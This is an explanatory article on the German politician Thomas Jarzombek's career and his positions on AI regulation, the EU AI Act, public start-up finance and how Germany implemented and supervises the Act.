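# Thomas Jarzombek on AI regulation, the EU AI Act and start-ups

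## From IT entrepreneur to start-up commissioner, until 2021

Thomas Jarzombek, born in Düsseldorf on 28 April 1973, is a German Christian Democratic Union (CDU) politician. He founded an IT company at 23 and has represented Düsseldorf in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, since 2009. From 2019 to 2021 he was the economics ministry's commissioner for the digital economy and start-ups. Since 6 May 2025 he has been Parliamentary State Secretary at the Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation, which Chancellor Friedrich Merz's government created when it took office.

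A Parliamentary State Secretary is a member of the Bundestag who assists a federal minister. The holder answers questions in parliament, speaks for the ministry in debates and committees, and stands in for the minister at public events. The holder is not in the cabinet, which under the German constitution consists only of the chancellor and the ministers, and each minister runs their ministry on their own responsibility. Jarzombek can therefore argue for a position on AI inside the ministry and defend it outside, but the decision lies with his minister, though Jarzombek has his own vote in the Bundestag. The minister is Karsten Wildberger, a former chief executive of the electronics retailer Ceconomy. He was still in office on 19 November 2026, when Euronews' *Wildberger* (2026) carried his call for Europe to catch up with the United States and China in AI.

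His main complaint about European policy concerns the EU's AI law. In September 2026, as Deutschlandfunk's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reported, he called it a very complicated set of rules that had not brought developers to Europe.

### The law in outline

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since 1 August 2024. Its duties depend mostly on what a system is for. It bans a few uses, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition at work or in schools, with narrow exceptions for medical and safety purposes.

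High-risk systems are legal but face the strictest requirements. A system counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a machine, or if it is used in certain fields, such as hiring, credit scoring, education or policing. A company that sells software for sorting job applications must manage the software's risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. It must also complete a conformity assessment before the product goes on the market. Compliance costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, which is why start-ups come up so often in arguments about the law.

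Transparency duties are lighter. People must be able to tell when they are dealing with a chatbot, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it. None of these duties apply to a spam filter or a recommendation feature in a game.

General-purpose AI models, such as large language models, have their own chapter because nobody can predict what customers will use them for. Their providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider of such a model must also test it for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The maximum fine for banned uses is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small companies and start-ups it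 is the lower of the two. The duties were to start in stages, and the EU changed the timetable in 2026.

### Company and parliament

Jarzombek joined the CDU in 1990. He began studying economics in Düsseldorf in 1993, passed the intermediate examination in 1996 and founded an IT services company the same year, but did not complete a degree. According to the local news site Ddorf-Aktuell's *Düsseldorf*, he was the company's managing partner until 2013. He joined the Düsseldorf city council in 1999, the state parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia in 2005 and the Bundestag in 2009, so he was both a businessman and an elected politician for some fourteen years. IT service firms usually fund their growth from what customers pay them, whereas the start-ups he later looked after as commissioner often spend investors' money for years before they earn any of their own.

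In the state parliament he spoke for the CDU on media policy. In the Bundestag he joined the subcommittee on new media and the parliamentary inquiry into the internet and digital society, and in 2012 he founded cnetz, an association for internet policy. He then became digital-policy spokesman of the CDU/CSU group, the joint parliamentary group of the CDU and its Bavarian sister party, and held that post until 2018. WeAreDevelopers' *Thomas Jarzombek*, a speaker biography for a developers' conference, puts the start in 2013, while UnternehmerTUM's *Thomas Jarzombek*, from the start-up centre in Munich, puts it in 2014. The first date may refer to the September 2013 election and the second to early 2014, when the Bundestag set up its committee on the digital agenda.

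### Commissioner from 2019, not 2018

The biographies also differ on when Jarzombek became commissioner for the digital economy and start-ups. The ministry's CV, BMDS's *Thomas Jarzombek*, and the UnternehmerTUM biography give 2018, while WeAreDevelopers gives 2019. This difference matters more because the federal cabinet adopted its AI strategy in November 2018, and the earlier date would make him the government's start-up commissioner at the time.

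Documents from his term show that Jarzombek became start-up commissioner in 2019. A CV from those years on the site of the German-Greek chamber of commerce, AHK Griechenland's *Thomas Jarzombek*, lists him as coordinator for aerospace policy since 11 April 2018 and start-up commissioner since 31 July 2019. Ddorf-Aktuell reported at the time that the economics minister, Peter Altmaier, had named him start-up commissioner that Wednesday. In September 2019 the government explained the new post to parliament in the Bundesregierung's *Stärkung der Bereiche Mittelstand und Digitales im Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Energie* (2019), a written answer to members of the far-right AfD. Their question cites a ministry press release of 31 July 2019, and the answer describes Jarzombek as the contact for business "in future". The ministry's present CV is imprecise about dates. It starts the aerospace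 post in 2017, before the cabinet that appointed him existed, and seems to date posts by parliamentary term.

When the cabinet adopted the AI strategy, Jarzombek was coordinating aerospace policy. His closest traceable link to the strategy dates from after the 2017 election, when he belonged to the working group that negotiated digital policy for the coalition of CDU/CSU and Social Democrats. The resulting agreement announced a national master plan for AI, but his role as one of several negotiators does not show that he helped write the strategy.

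Jarzombek did not take charge of the strategy in 2019 either. In the same reorganisation, the ministry created an AI staff unit, and the federal government told parliament that this unit was responsible for carrying out and developing the strategy. The unit was also to work on a European data infrastructure, build a Franco-German research network and hold a round table on AI and data protection in companies. According to an article on the new posts by the trade fair Hannover Messe, a civil servant, Marco-Alexander Breit, headed the unit, and Jarzombek's position was unpaid.

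His own brief was dialogue with the digital industry and start-ups, and questions of digital society. The government named two projects for him, its blockchain strategy and digital platforms, and the staff unit's tasks included drafting the blockchain strategy. He was also to press for better conditions in finance, in regulation and in how the state buys technology. He had listed the same three points on the day of his appointment, when he told Ddorf-Aktuell that he wanted to open the digital market further to start-ups and smaller firms. A public contract gives a young company revenue and a reference customer without the founders giving up shares. It requires no new fund, but officials must be willing to buy from a supplier with a short record.

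The AfD members who asked the question complained that responsibility for digital policy was spread across 14 ministries and that new posts only added to the confusion. The complaint had merit. Six years later, a different government set up a digital ministry, and Jarzombek joined it.

### The AI strategy and its money

In key points dated 18 July 2018, the Bundesregierung (2018) undertook to hold expert hearings and a public consultation, finish the strategy by the end of November and present it at the government's digital summit in Nuremberg. The cabinet adopted it on 15 November. The strategy aimed to make Germany and Europe a leading location for AI, and "AI made in Germany" a mark of quality. AI development was to serve the common good and be based on a broad public debate about ethics and law. The promises included at least 100 additional professorships, help for smaller companies in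 adopting AI, and better conditions for start-ups. According to the Deutscher Bundestag papers on the strategy, the research, economy and labour ministries coordinated it jointly from the start.

The government announced about €3 billion up to and including 2025, which would be some €430 million a year if spread evenly over seven years. The 2019 budget contained €50 million under the heading created for the strategy, according to the government's reply to another parliamentary question. The two figures are not directly comparable, since ministries could also pay for AI projects from their ordinary budgets. Critics objected to this use of ordinary budgets. Hannover Messe, citing the business daily Handelsblatt among others, reported that a large part of the €3 billion was not additional money and would have to come from cuts elsewhere. In June 2020 the coalition added €2 billion as part of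 its stimulus package against the pandemic recession, which brought the total to €5 billion by 2025. The cabinet updated the strategy in December 2020. The increase came during Jarzombek's term as commissioner, but the coalition's leaders decided on it.

After one year the Bundesregierung (2019) published an interim report that mostly lists activities. The research and economics ministries had put a map of AI applications online, and a networking conference in September 2019 had gathered more than 250 people who advise smaller companies. The economics ministry's work on *Reallabore*, or regulatory sandboxes, was of more lasting interest. In a sandbox, a company tries out a new technology under real conditions for a limited time, under official supervision and sometimes with exemptions from existing rules. The ministry launched a strategy for sandboxes in December 2018 and published a handbook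 in July 2019. The AI Act later adopted the same instrument and required every member state to offer at least one sandbox for AI.

The industry association Bitkom (2019) was unimpressed by the number of plans. Its president, Achim Berg, saw the AI strategy as one of a growing series of papers, including those on blockchain and mobile networks, that lacked a common framework. His first demand was for coherence, even though the companies he represented stood to gain from more public spending.

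### How public money reached start-ups

On finance, the first item in his brief, Jarzombek had more to show. By 2019 a German founder could raise the first few hundred thousand euros fairly easily, but a company that needed €50 million to expand often had to turn to American or Asian investors, and ownership, and sometimes the headquarters, tended to move abroad as a result. *Peter Altmaier calls for more venture capital in Germany*, from the Technical University of Munich, reports a speech in which Altmaier said that once companies are successful and start growing, "they can no longer find financing here". He thought Germany had people with money but lacked investors who knew how to judge such companies.

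If that is right, a state that just hands out more money will spend it badly, because officials know even less about judging start-ups than insurance companies do. The government therefore chose to invest through professional investors. KfW Capital, which the state development bank KfW set up in 2018, buys shares in venture capital funds, and the funds choose the companies. Jarzombek sat on its advisory board from 2018 to 2022, so he was involved in start-up finance before the commissioner's post began.

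Under its standard programme of those years, KfW Capital could invest up to just under 20 percent of a fund, and no more than €25 million. If it invested the maximum in a €125 million fund, other investors would contribute four euros for every public euro. Over the ten years that such a fund typically runs, fifteen to twenty cents of each public euro would go to the fund's managers, at the customary fee of around 2 percent a year, and the rest would buy shares in companies. If the fund paid €5 million for a tenth of a software start-up, €1 million of that would come from KfW Capital. If the start-up failed, KfW Capital would lose its €1 million and the other investors their €4 million. If a buyer later paid €200 million for the whole company and the fund still held its tenth, the fund would receive €20 million. KfW Capital's part would be €4 million, less the managers' share of the profit.

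The Future Fund (*Zukunftsfonds*), which the government launched in 2021, applied the same idea on a larger scale and to later stages of growth. It is a pool of €10 billion that several public investors draw on, rather than a single fund. Jarzombek explained it that year in a podcast, fyyd's *We are not only spending 10 bn € on startups*, and counted another €5 to 6 billion from older programmes, for a total of €15 to 16 billion. According to the podcast's summary, private investors were to provide half of the money in each case. The largest share, €3 billion, was to go to the European Investment Fund, an EU institution that invests in venture funds. The High-Tech Gründerfonds, a public-private fund for very young companies, was to get money for a fourth fund.

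The summary also mentions that a venture fund had to invest in Germany roughly as much as it received from the programme. In the example above, that is €25 million out of €125 million, and the managers could invest most of the rest abroad if they saw better companies there. A stricter rule would have kept more money in Germany but deterred the experienced international funds whose judgement the state wanted to use. The condition covered location but not technology, so AI companies had to compete for the money with biotech firms and online shops. Rocket companies could compete for it too. Jarzombek, still aerospace coordinator, said in the same podcast that Germany was investing in rocket technology and had adapted some of the strategies of Elon Musk's SpaceX.

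Private co-investment protects taxpayers against the worst choices, because private investors lose money alongside the state. But it does not prove that those investors would have stayed away without public money, and the programme's usefulness depends on whether they would have. Nobody could answer that question during Jarzombek's term, because the Future Fund was only months old when he left office and a venture fund needs most of a decade before anyone can judge its returns.

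German insurers and pension schemes manage very large sums but invest little in venture capital, partly because a single fund is too small and too risky for them. The Future Fund therefore provided for a growth fund that would spread their money across many venture funds, with the state investing alongside them.

A separate tax law from the finance ministry, which took effect in July 2021, dealt with employee shares. Start-ups that cannot match the salaries of large companies often offer shares instead. Until then, the tax office taxed these shares as wages immediately, so employees owed tax on something they could not sell. The new law postponed the tax until the sale, but for no longer than twelve years, and employees who changed jobs earlier still had to pay on leaving. Because people in the industry change jobs often, much of the problem remained.

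The CDU/CSU lost the federal election of September 2021 and went into opposition that December. On 5 January 2022 the new cabinet gave the aerospace post to the Green MP Anna Christmann, according to BMWK's *Federal Government appoints commissioners and coordinators* (2022). The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, during Jarzombek's last months as commissioner, and negotiations over it had barely begun.

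## In opposition while the AI Act was negotiated, 2021 to 2025

In late 2021 Jarzombek ran for the chair of the Mittelstands- und Wirtschaftsunion (MIT), the business wing of the CDU and CSU, and lost to fellow Bundestag member Gitta Connemann. The CDU/CSU group then made him its spokesman for education, research and technology assessment. He had given up his earlier post as its digital spokesman by 2018, though people often still call him that. Reinhard Brandl of the CSU now held that post, and Ronja Kemmer of the CDU was the group's rapporteur on the AI Act. Jarzombek sat on the digital committee, where the Bundestag discussed the law, but others spoke for his group there.

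The group had little power over the law. The Commission had proposed it, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council each adopted their own version. The three institutions then negotiated the final text in a trilogue. Olaf Scholz's government of Social Democrats (SPD), Greens and liberals (FDP) represented Germany in the Council. An opposition group could only table a motion asking the government to argue for certain changes, and the coalition had the votes to reject it.

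### What the group asked for

The group tabled such a motion in September 2022. It tabled a second, longer one on 4 July 2023, the CDU/CSU-Fraktion's *Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023), Bundestag paper 20/7583. Only the group's leaders, Friedrich Merz and Alexander Dobrindt, signed the second motion by name, so its demands are those of the group. How much Jarzombek contributed to drafting them is unknown.

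ChatGPT had changed the negotiations by then. In December 2022 the Council still wanted to leave generative AI largely out of the law until the Commission had studied the matter. In June 2023 the Parliament added duties for "foundation models" ("general-purpose AI models" in the final law), large models on which other companies build their products. The group thought these models had the greatest potential in AI and worried that 73 percent of them came from the United States and 15 percent from China. The figures came from a feasibility study for LEAM, a project for large European AI models promoted by the KI Bundesverband, the association of German AI companies. The association wanted a large data centre for such models, so it had an interest in showing how far Europe lagged.

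On the day of the Parliament's vote, the KI Bundesverband (2023) had accused it of an unfounded and disproportionate fear of a new technology. The group was milder than the association. It welcomed the Parliament's attempt to adapt the rules to each sector and avoid regulating the same product twice, and listed the changes it still wanted.

The group wanted the definition of AI to centre on machine learning. Both drafts also covered "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", so the group feared that the law could retroactively cover conventional software. For example, a program that calculates a benefit from rules its developers wrote might count as AI.

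The group wanted to drop environmental harm as a criterion for high-risk systems, because almost any application might otherwise qualify. It wanted education software to count as high-risk only if it helped decide who gets into a school or university, and software that places targeted job advertisements not to count at all. The group also asked for leaner technical documentation and wanted to drop a separate assessment of effects on fundamental rights. If that failed, it wanted the government to at least remove a six-week consultation from the procedure.

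The motion called for documentation duties only for very large developers of general-purpose AI models, following the example of the EU's Digital Services Act, which places its heaviest duties on the biggest online platforms. Smaller developers would follow the light rules for systems that are not high-risk, and copyright duties would move to copyright law. The group justified the documentation duties by saying that companies that buy a model need the information to comply with the law themselves. But that is also a reason not to exempt smaller developers, because a start-up that builds a hiring tool on a small German model needs the same information as one that builds on a large American model, and under the motion it would have had no right to it.

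Under the remaining demands, companies in a regulatory sandbox, or test environment, would be able to use data more easily and would have to meet fewer environmental conditions. Start-ups would get lighter documentation requirements, a better chance to help write technical standards, and a single EU online portal for the formalities of doing business in another member state.

### Jarzombek's own case against the draft

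The Bundestag planned a first debate for 7 July but took it off the agenda, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Abgesetzt* (2023), and held it on 13 October. Kemmer opened for the group. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Debatte über die Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023) reports that she argued that start-ups and smaller companies lack the legal departments that international technology groups use to handle bureaucracy, and that well-known AI companies had threatened to leave.

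In his speech, recorded in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht 129. Sitzung* (2023), Jarzombek argued that Germany must not become the world champion of regulation and forget to look at AI from the market's side. He cited the GDPR as a precedent, because its supporters had promised European champions that never appeared. He kept his objection general, naming no article of the draft and none of the motion's detailed demands. He spent most of his time on what he thought the state should do besides regulating. He wanted more federal money for AI, data centres for start-ups and open-source developers, and public contracts.

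Jarzombek said American technology companies were so big because the defence research agency DARPA and then the Pentagon gave them gigantic orders. That is at best half right. Military money paid for much of the early work on chips and the internet, but Google and Meta grew large on advertising, and Amazon on retail and cloud services. His German example supported his argument better. The state of Baden-Württemberg had placed a large order with Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg start-up that developed language models, and he asked where the federal government's orders were.

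Tabea Rößner, the Green chair of the digital committee, compared the electricity use of ChatGPT queries with that of the city of Oldenburg. Jarzombek replied that Germany should restart its last three nuclear power stations and run the data centres on them.

The FDP's Maximilian Funke-Kaiser made the sharpest attack on the CDU/CSU. He pointed out that its governments had adopted an AI strategy in 2018 and updated it in 2020 without mentioning generative AI either time, although OpenAI presented GPT-1 and GPT-3 in those years. Jarzombek replied that the strategy had deliberately been open to all technologies. That explains why it did not list every method, but because it set no priorities, it also gave nobody a reason to train a large German model in the field's early years.

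Funke-Kaiser sounded much like the opposition on regulation. He argued that "Big Tech" can absorb any amount of bureaucracy, so excessive rules protect Microsoft and Google from small competitors. Brandl added that German AI companies did not know whether the law would apply to them, what compliance would cost or what they risked by breaking a rule. He thought the priority should be getting more European models rather than perfectly regulating the few that existed.

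These arguments about cost and uncertainty were plausible, though nobody could quantify either while the text was still changing. But they do not explain the gap in the group's own statistics, because American and Chinese companies had built their lead before the AI Act imposed any duties.

### The committee debate and the London summit

The digital committee took up the motion on 15 November 2023, together with the government's report on the AI Safety Summit that Britain had hosted two weeks earlier. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023), Brandl and Catarina dos Santos-Wintz spoke for the CDU/CSU. Jarzombek did not speak on either item.

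Digital ministers from 28 states had met at the summit to discuss the dangers of the most capable systems. State Secretary Daniela Kluckert reported that they had agreed on a joint declaration and an expert panel led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Britain and the United States were each planning an AI safety institute, and an AfD member asked whether Germany would found one too. Kluckert said none was planned. She and her colleagues stressed that Germany had pressed the hosts to discuss opportunities as well. Dos Santos-Wintz asked whether they were dissatisfied with anything else about the summit, and Kluckert named no other point.

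By this time the government had moved closer to the opposition's position on general-purpose AI models. Brandl had read in the press that Germany and France were resisting stricter rules for these models, and he asked what the government wanted. Anna Christmann, who had taken over Jarzombek's former posts for start-ups and aerospace, answered that the law should separate the development of a model from its use. Developers would provide transparency and basic information, and the main duties would apply to uses. A few days later Germany, France and Italy proposed codes of conduct for the developers, at first without penalties. This was less strict than the motion, which had accepted legal duties for the largest developers.

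Joana Cotar, a member without a group, brought up Bengio's charge that Germany and France were endangering the law to protect national champions such as Aleph Alpha. Christmann did not address the charge directly. She said the government wanted to finish the negotiations quickly and create the best conditions for developers of AI models in Europe.

Rößner saw a contradiction in the motion, because the group wanted every member state to apply the law in the same way but opposed large new authorities in Brussels that might ensure this. The group could have replied that it objected only to the size of such authorities, but it had not said who would settle differences between national regulators. Anke Domscheit-Berg of the Left objected to the exemption for job advertisements, because such systems had already shown risks of discrimination in practice. The FDP's Maximilian Mordhorst agreed with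 much of the motion but found civil rights missing from it. Much of the session dealt with facial recognition in public places, on which the motion made no proposals.

The coalition and the Left voted against the motion, the CDU/CSU voted for it and the AfD abstained. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2023), three other committees voted the same way that day, including the education and research committee, to which Jarzombek belonged.

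### The deal and the German vote

Negotiators in Brussels reached an agreement on the night of 8 to 9 December 2023. In *Europäischer Rechtsrahmen für Künstliche Intelligenz verabschiedet* (2023), the SPD-Fraktion celebrated the world's first comprehensive AI law. The dispute continued inside the German government because the FDP's digital minister, Volker Wissing, held out for changes. A German abstention, combined with French doubts, could have endangered the majority in the Council.

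In January 2024 the KI Bundesverband, which had harshly condemned the Parliament's draft, warned that failing to pass the law could do more harm than the law itself, because of the uncertainty that would follow. The fear was reasonable, because the European elections were due in June, a new Commission might have started again, and companies would have had to develop products for years without knowing the rules. Christmann had made a similar argument in November. On 30 January the government agreed to support the text, and on 2 February the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved it.

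Opponents of overregulation thus wanted different things. Many companies preferred an imperfect law to none and shifted their efforts to how Germany would apply it. In March, Bitkom's *AI Act noch viele Fragen offen* (2024) warned the government against making the national rules so strict that companies had no room to innovate. In May, Kilian (2024) asked the Bundestag on behalf of the KI Bundesverband for lean procedures and clear responsibilities to avoid unnecessary delays in approvals.

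The final text met some of the group's demands from July 2023:

| Demand in motion 20/7583 | Final AI Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Definition centred on machine learning | Includes logic- and knowledge-based systems that draw inferences, but not software that only executes rules written by people | Partly met |
| No environmental criterion for high-risk systems | The test refers to health, safety and fundamental rights | Met |
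| In education, only admission software is high-risk | Also covers software that grades, steers learning or monitors exams | Not met |
| Targeted job advertising is not high-risk | It is high-risk | Not met |
| No separate fundamental rights assessment, or at least no six-week consultation | The assessment remains for public bodies and some private users, without the six-week consultation | Partly met |
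| Documentation duties only for the largest model developers | Duties for all, with relief for open-source models and extra duties for models with systemic risk | Partly met |
| No copyright duties for models | Developers need a copyright policy and must summarise their training content | Not met |
| Easier data use in sandboxes | Companies may reuse personal data there for certain projects in the public interest | Partly met |
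| Relief for start-ups and small firms | Simpler documentation, free priority access to sandboxes and lower maximum fines | Largely met |

The group cannot take credit for the demands that succeeded, because the committees had rejected its motion and several governments and business associations wanted the same changes. Its demands on hiring and education failed. In those areas a faulty system can deprive a person of a job or a degree, and the Parliament insisted on protection.

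### Computing power, large models and schools

Jarzombek's part is easier to trace in research policy, his own field. The CDU/CSU-Fraktion's motion of 19 September, *Künstliche Intelligenz als Schlüsseltechnologie für Deutschlands Zukunft stärken* (2023), took up the group's July position paper, *Künstliche Intelligenz als Schlüsseltechnologie für Deutschlands Zukunft* (2023). He was the motion's rapporteur in the education and research committee, whose report, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2024), sets out the motion's demands.

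The group wanted Germany to expand its public supercomputers in Jülich, Stuttgart and Garching so that developers could train large AI models there, and to reserve capacity for start-ups, smaller companies and open-source developers. Researchers and companies had to apply for computing time and compete for it with climate simulations and other projects. The group complained that they often waited so long that their projects were out of date. It also wanted the state to act as an "anchor customer" by placing large early orders with young companies, as the state already did with makers of small rockets. Jarzombek knew that model from his years as aerospace coordinator. The group also called for long-term funding for the AI professorships, and for AI software that federal offices and educational institutions could run on their own servers.

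A data centre for AI seemed feasible. In written answers for the Bundestag, Wessels (2023) supported public co-financing of training infrastructure, which the KI Bundesverband had estimated would cost €300 million. Deciding who could use it was harder. State Secretary Mario Brandenburg told the committee on 29 November 2023 that the research ministry wanted to open public computers to start-ups, but only before they brought a product to market, in line with EU state aid rules, which restrict subsidies that favour individual companies. Free computing time for a commercial product can be such a subsidy.

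Brandenburg was presenting the ministry's AI action plan, which had 50 measures. The KI Bundesverband (2023) had welcomed it in August and praised its aims on infrastructure, data and university spin-offs. Jarzombek called it "hot air". According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 61. Sitzung* (2023), he found little new in it apart from a funding line for generative AI, and accused the ministry of simulating government work. He worried that Germany was becoming dependent in yet another technology. OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, that month and then taken him back, which Jarzombek saw as a warning against relying on Silicon Valley. He mentioned the public debate about whether AI might wipe out humanity, but took no side in it.

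He found better news in the private sector. He said the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, was putting €2 billion into AI in Heilbronn and Aleph Alpha had received an investment of €500 million, both without the government's involvement. But in 2024 Aleph Alpha gave up competing with the largest language models and concentrated on software that helps companies and authorities use AI.

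In brief remarks on schools, Jarzombek told the committee that AI could open up "incredible" opportunities in education and that he did not understand why nobody was making progress. This fits with the group's position on the AI Act, as it wanted to keep learning software out of the high-risk category. But the final law covers systems that steer learning, because software that adapts lessons to a pupil may also determine how far that pupil gets.

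The two sides also disagreed about AI funding. In the October debate Jarzombek called the government's figure of €1.6 billion for AI during the parliamentary term "simply invented" and said that it was cutting federal AI funds by more than 20 percent. His doubt probably came from the action plan's summary, which, according to written questions in the Bundestag papers, listed measures worth just under €1.2 billion and gave no figures beyond 2024. The SPD countered in June 2024 that AI spending had risen from €85 million in 2020 to more than €400 million in 2023. The two claims can both be true, since spending could have risen until 2023 and fallen in the next budget. Christmann reminded Jarzombek that his side had promised €5 billion for AI and spent little more than €1 billion of it.

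The education and research committee held a hearing on the motion in May 2024 and rejected it on 12 June, with only the CDU/CSU in favour. The SPD asked how the CDU/CSU would pay for its proposals, and the Greens criticised the lack of a European approach. The Greens' criticism was fair for a plan about large models, because the computing power these models need grows quickly and Germany's neighbours were trying to solve the same problem.

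### The case for a digital ministry

In the motion on the AI Act, the group had also complained about how the government organised its work. The justice and economics ministries shared formal responsibility for the law, while the ministry for digital affairs and transport was to negotiate in Brussels. The group blamed this arrangement, and quarrels between the three coalition parties, for Germany's weak influence. The SPD's Holger Becker replied that ministries are supposed to bring in different expertise before they agree on a position.

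The CDU and CSU promised a separate digital ministry in their manifestos for the 2021 and 2025 elections. Bitkom and other business associations had called for one for years. Jarzombek gave an argument for it in October 2023, when he told the Bundestag that he was still looking for the person in the government who was really keen on AI. But in that speech and in his committee statement in November, he asked for contracts, money and computing power and did not mention a new ministry.

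Scholz's coalition collapsed in November 2024, and the CDU/CSU won the election of 23 February 2025. On 6 May, his first day as chancellor, Merz created the digital ministry by decree and moved units from several other ministries and the Chancellery into it. Jarzombek and his party colleague Philipp Amthor became its Parliamentary State Secretaries. The ministry also became responsible for bringing the AI Act into German law.

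## Applying and loosening the AI Act in government, 2025 and 2026

The digital ministry had to apply the AI Act in Germany with as little bureaucracy as possible, and it also wanted to loosen the law in Brussels. Every member state had to name its supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025, three months after Jarzombek took office, and Germany missed the deadline. The Act's bans had applied since February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose AI models began on 2 August. The duties for high-risk systems, which worry start-ups most, were to follow in 2026 and 2027.

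### What Jarzombek told the committee

Jarzombek set out his position in the Bundestag's digital committee on 12 November 2025, a week before the European Commission presented its plans to simplify EU digital law. According to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokollauszug der 11. Sitzung* (2025), the AfD's Ruben Rupp asked him whether he still thought the AI Act was right or had some sympathy for the American approach of less bureaucracy and cheaper energy.

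Jarzombek answered that the ministry was pushing for a very extensive package to make the AI Act less bureaucratic and easier to handle. He took the American plans and similar ones in China very seriously, and said Europe had to become faster, better and stronger. But he said that AI must not run "completely uncontrolled", and cited Yoshua Bengio's warnings. He did not say which duties he would cut. The committee discussed the simplification package only after the public part of the meeting had ended.

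In the same session he defended another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, which restricts the largest platforms. He complained that a big American company was changing its server products almost overnight so that customers would end up in a single cloud, and said the IT industry had a long history of dirty tricks against competitors. He therefore supports rules that restrain dominant companies and give smaller ones a chance, while objecting to those whose paperwork burdens small companies most.

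He also reported that the ministries had agreed on common positions, with no "German vote", Brussels slang for a German abstention because the coalition in Berlin cannot agree. Germany had nearly abstained on the AI Act for this reason. He thanked the labour ministry, led by the Social Democrat Bärbel Bas, for its cooperation. The SPD's Johannes Schätzl said Germany had previously played little role in EU digital legislation, partly because no single ministry was in charge, and that feedback from Brussels was now good. His account supports the old CDU/CSU argument for a digital ministry, although the praise came from a coalition partner after only six months.

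### The implementing law, from cabinet to gazette

The cabinet adopted the implementing law on 11 February 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Federal Government draft bill to implement EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). Two days later the government sent it to the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, as especially urgent. The bill reached the Bundestag on 9 March as paper 21/4594, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026).

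Wildberger presented the bill at the first reading on Friday, 20 March, and the digital committee heard ten experts the following Monday. The Bundesrat gave its opinion on 27 March. The committee finished its work on 10 June, and the Bundestag passed the amended bill the next day. On 10 July the Bundesrat (2026) decided not to call the mediation committee, which could have reopened the text. The law appeared in the federal gazette on 28 July and took effect on 29 July, almost a year after the EU deadline.

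The Greens complained that they had urged the government to act in October 2025 but had to wait until March for a bill. The delay also weakened the government's own case, because business associations had been asking for clear responsibilities since 2024. For a year after the deadline, no German authority had a legal mandate to answer companies' questions about the AI Act.

### Who supervises what

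The Federal Network Agency, best known as the regulator of telecoms and energy networks, is responsible unless the law names someone else. The law names someone else quite often, as the final text in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) shows:

| AI system | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants for a private company | Federal Network Agency |
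| A bank's credit scoring | BaFin, the federal financial regulator |
| A safety component of a medical device, lift or toy | The authority that already supervises the product |
| AI in a state or municipal office | An authority that the state chooses |
| AI that a broadcaster or newspaper uses for journalism or advertising | An authority that the state chooses |
| High-risk systems of federal police, migration authorities or courts | An independent chamber at the Federal Network Agency |
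| AI in the federal tax administration | Federal Network Agency, with the finance ministry's consent |

For the last row, if the agency and the finance ministry do not agree by a deadline the agency sets, the case passes to the ministry, which then supervises its own tax officials. Public bodies also pay no fines for any violation.

The government used so many authorities because the AI Act itself assigns regulated products and financial services to their existing supervisors, unless a member state decides otherwise, and because these supervisors know the products. The Bundesrat (2026) wanted the Federal Network Agency to supervise AI in regulated products too, but the government's version prevailed. The Bundesrat's proposal would have given start-ups a single office for all questions about AI. But a medical device maker would have dealt with two authorities for one product, because the device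 itself would have stayed with its existing supervisor.

The bill provided for 43 new posts at the Federal Network Agency and put the yearly cost to public administration at about €49 million. The AfD quoted both numbers together as proof of a bloated bureaucracy. Only €15.9 million of the total falls on the federal government, and the other €33.1 million falls on the states and municipalities. The bill lists no costs for companies, on the grounds that their duties come directly from the EU. That is legally correct, but a start-up that has to document its software faces much the same work whichever law requires it.

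### How a start-up tests a hiring tool

A start-up that has written software to rank job applicants may find an employer willing to try it on real applications before it goes on sale. The AI Act allows such a test of a high-risk system outside a regulatory sandbox under certain conditions. Applicants must give informed consent, the start-up must be able to reverse or disregard the software's results, and the test may last six months, extendable once by another six.

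The start-up sends its test plan to the Federal Network Agency, which must approve the plan if it meets the conditions. If the agency does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved and the test can begin. The AI Act allows member states to require explicit permission instead, but the German government chose the faster option in the cabinet draft, and the Bundestag kept it.

The Bundestag widened the rule. The draft covered only systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring. The final law adds AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, because the EU was about to allow real-world tests of these too. A company with a diagnostic tool sends its test plan to the medical device authority, and the same 30 days apply.

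A fixed date matters a lot to a young company that pays salaries from investors' money. But an understaffed authority may let a bad plan through because nobody has read it. The agency supervises the test while it runs, which limits the damage but does not help an applicant whom faulty software has already put at the bottom of the list. Tacit approval also covers only the AI Act. The start-up still needs a lawful basis under the GDPR for processing the applications, and no 30-day rule applies there.

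### A centre that can only advise

With so many supervisors, two of them may judge the same kind of software differently. A coordination centre at the Federal Network Agency is supposed to prevent this. Under the cabinet draft, it would give other authorities expert help on request and work towards uniform answers to legal questions that concern all of them. The German internet industry association eco objected that the centre cannot issue instructions. If an authority in Bavaria treats a product as high-risk and one in Hamburg does not, the centre can say which it thinks is right, but neither has to follow its view.

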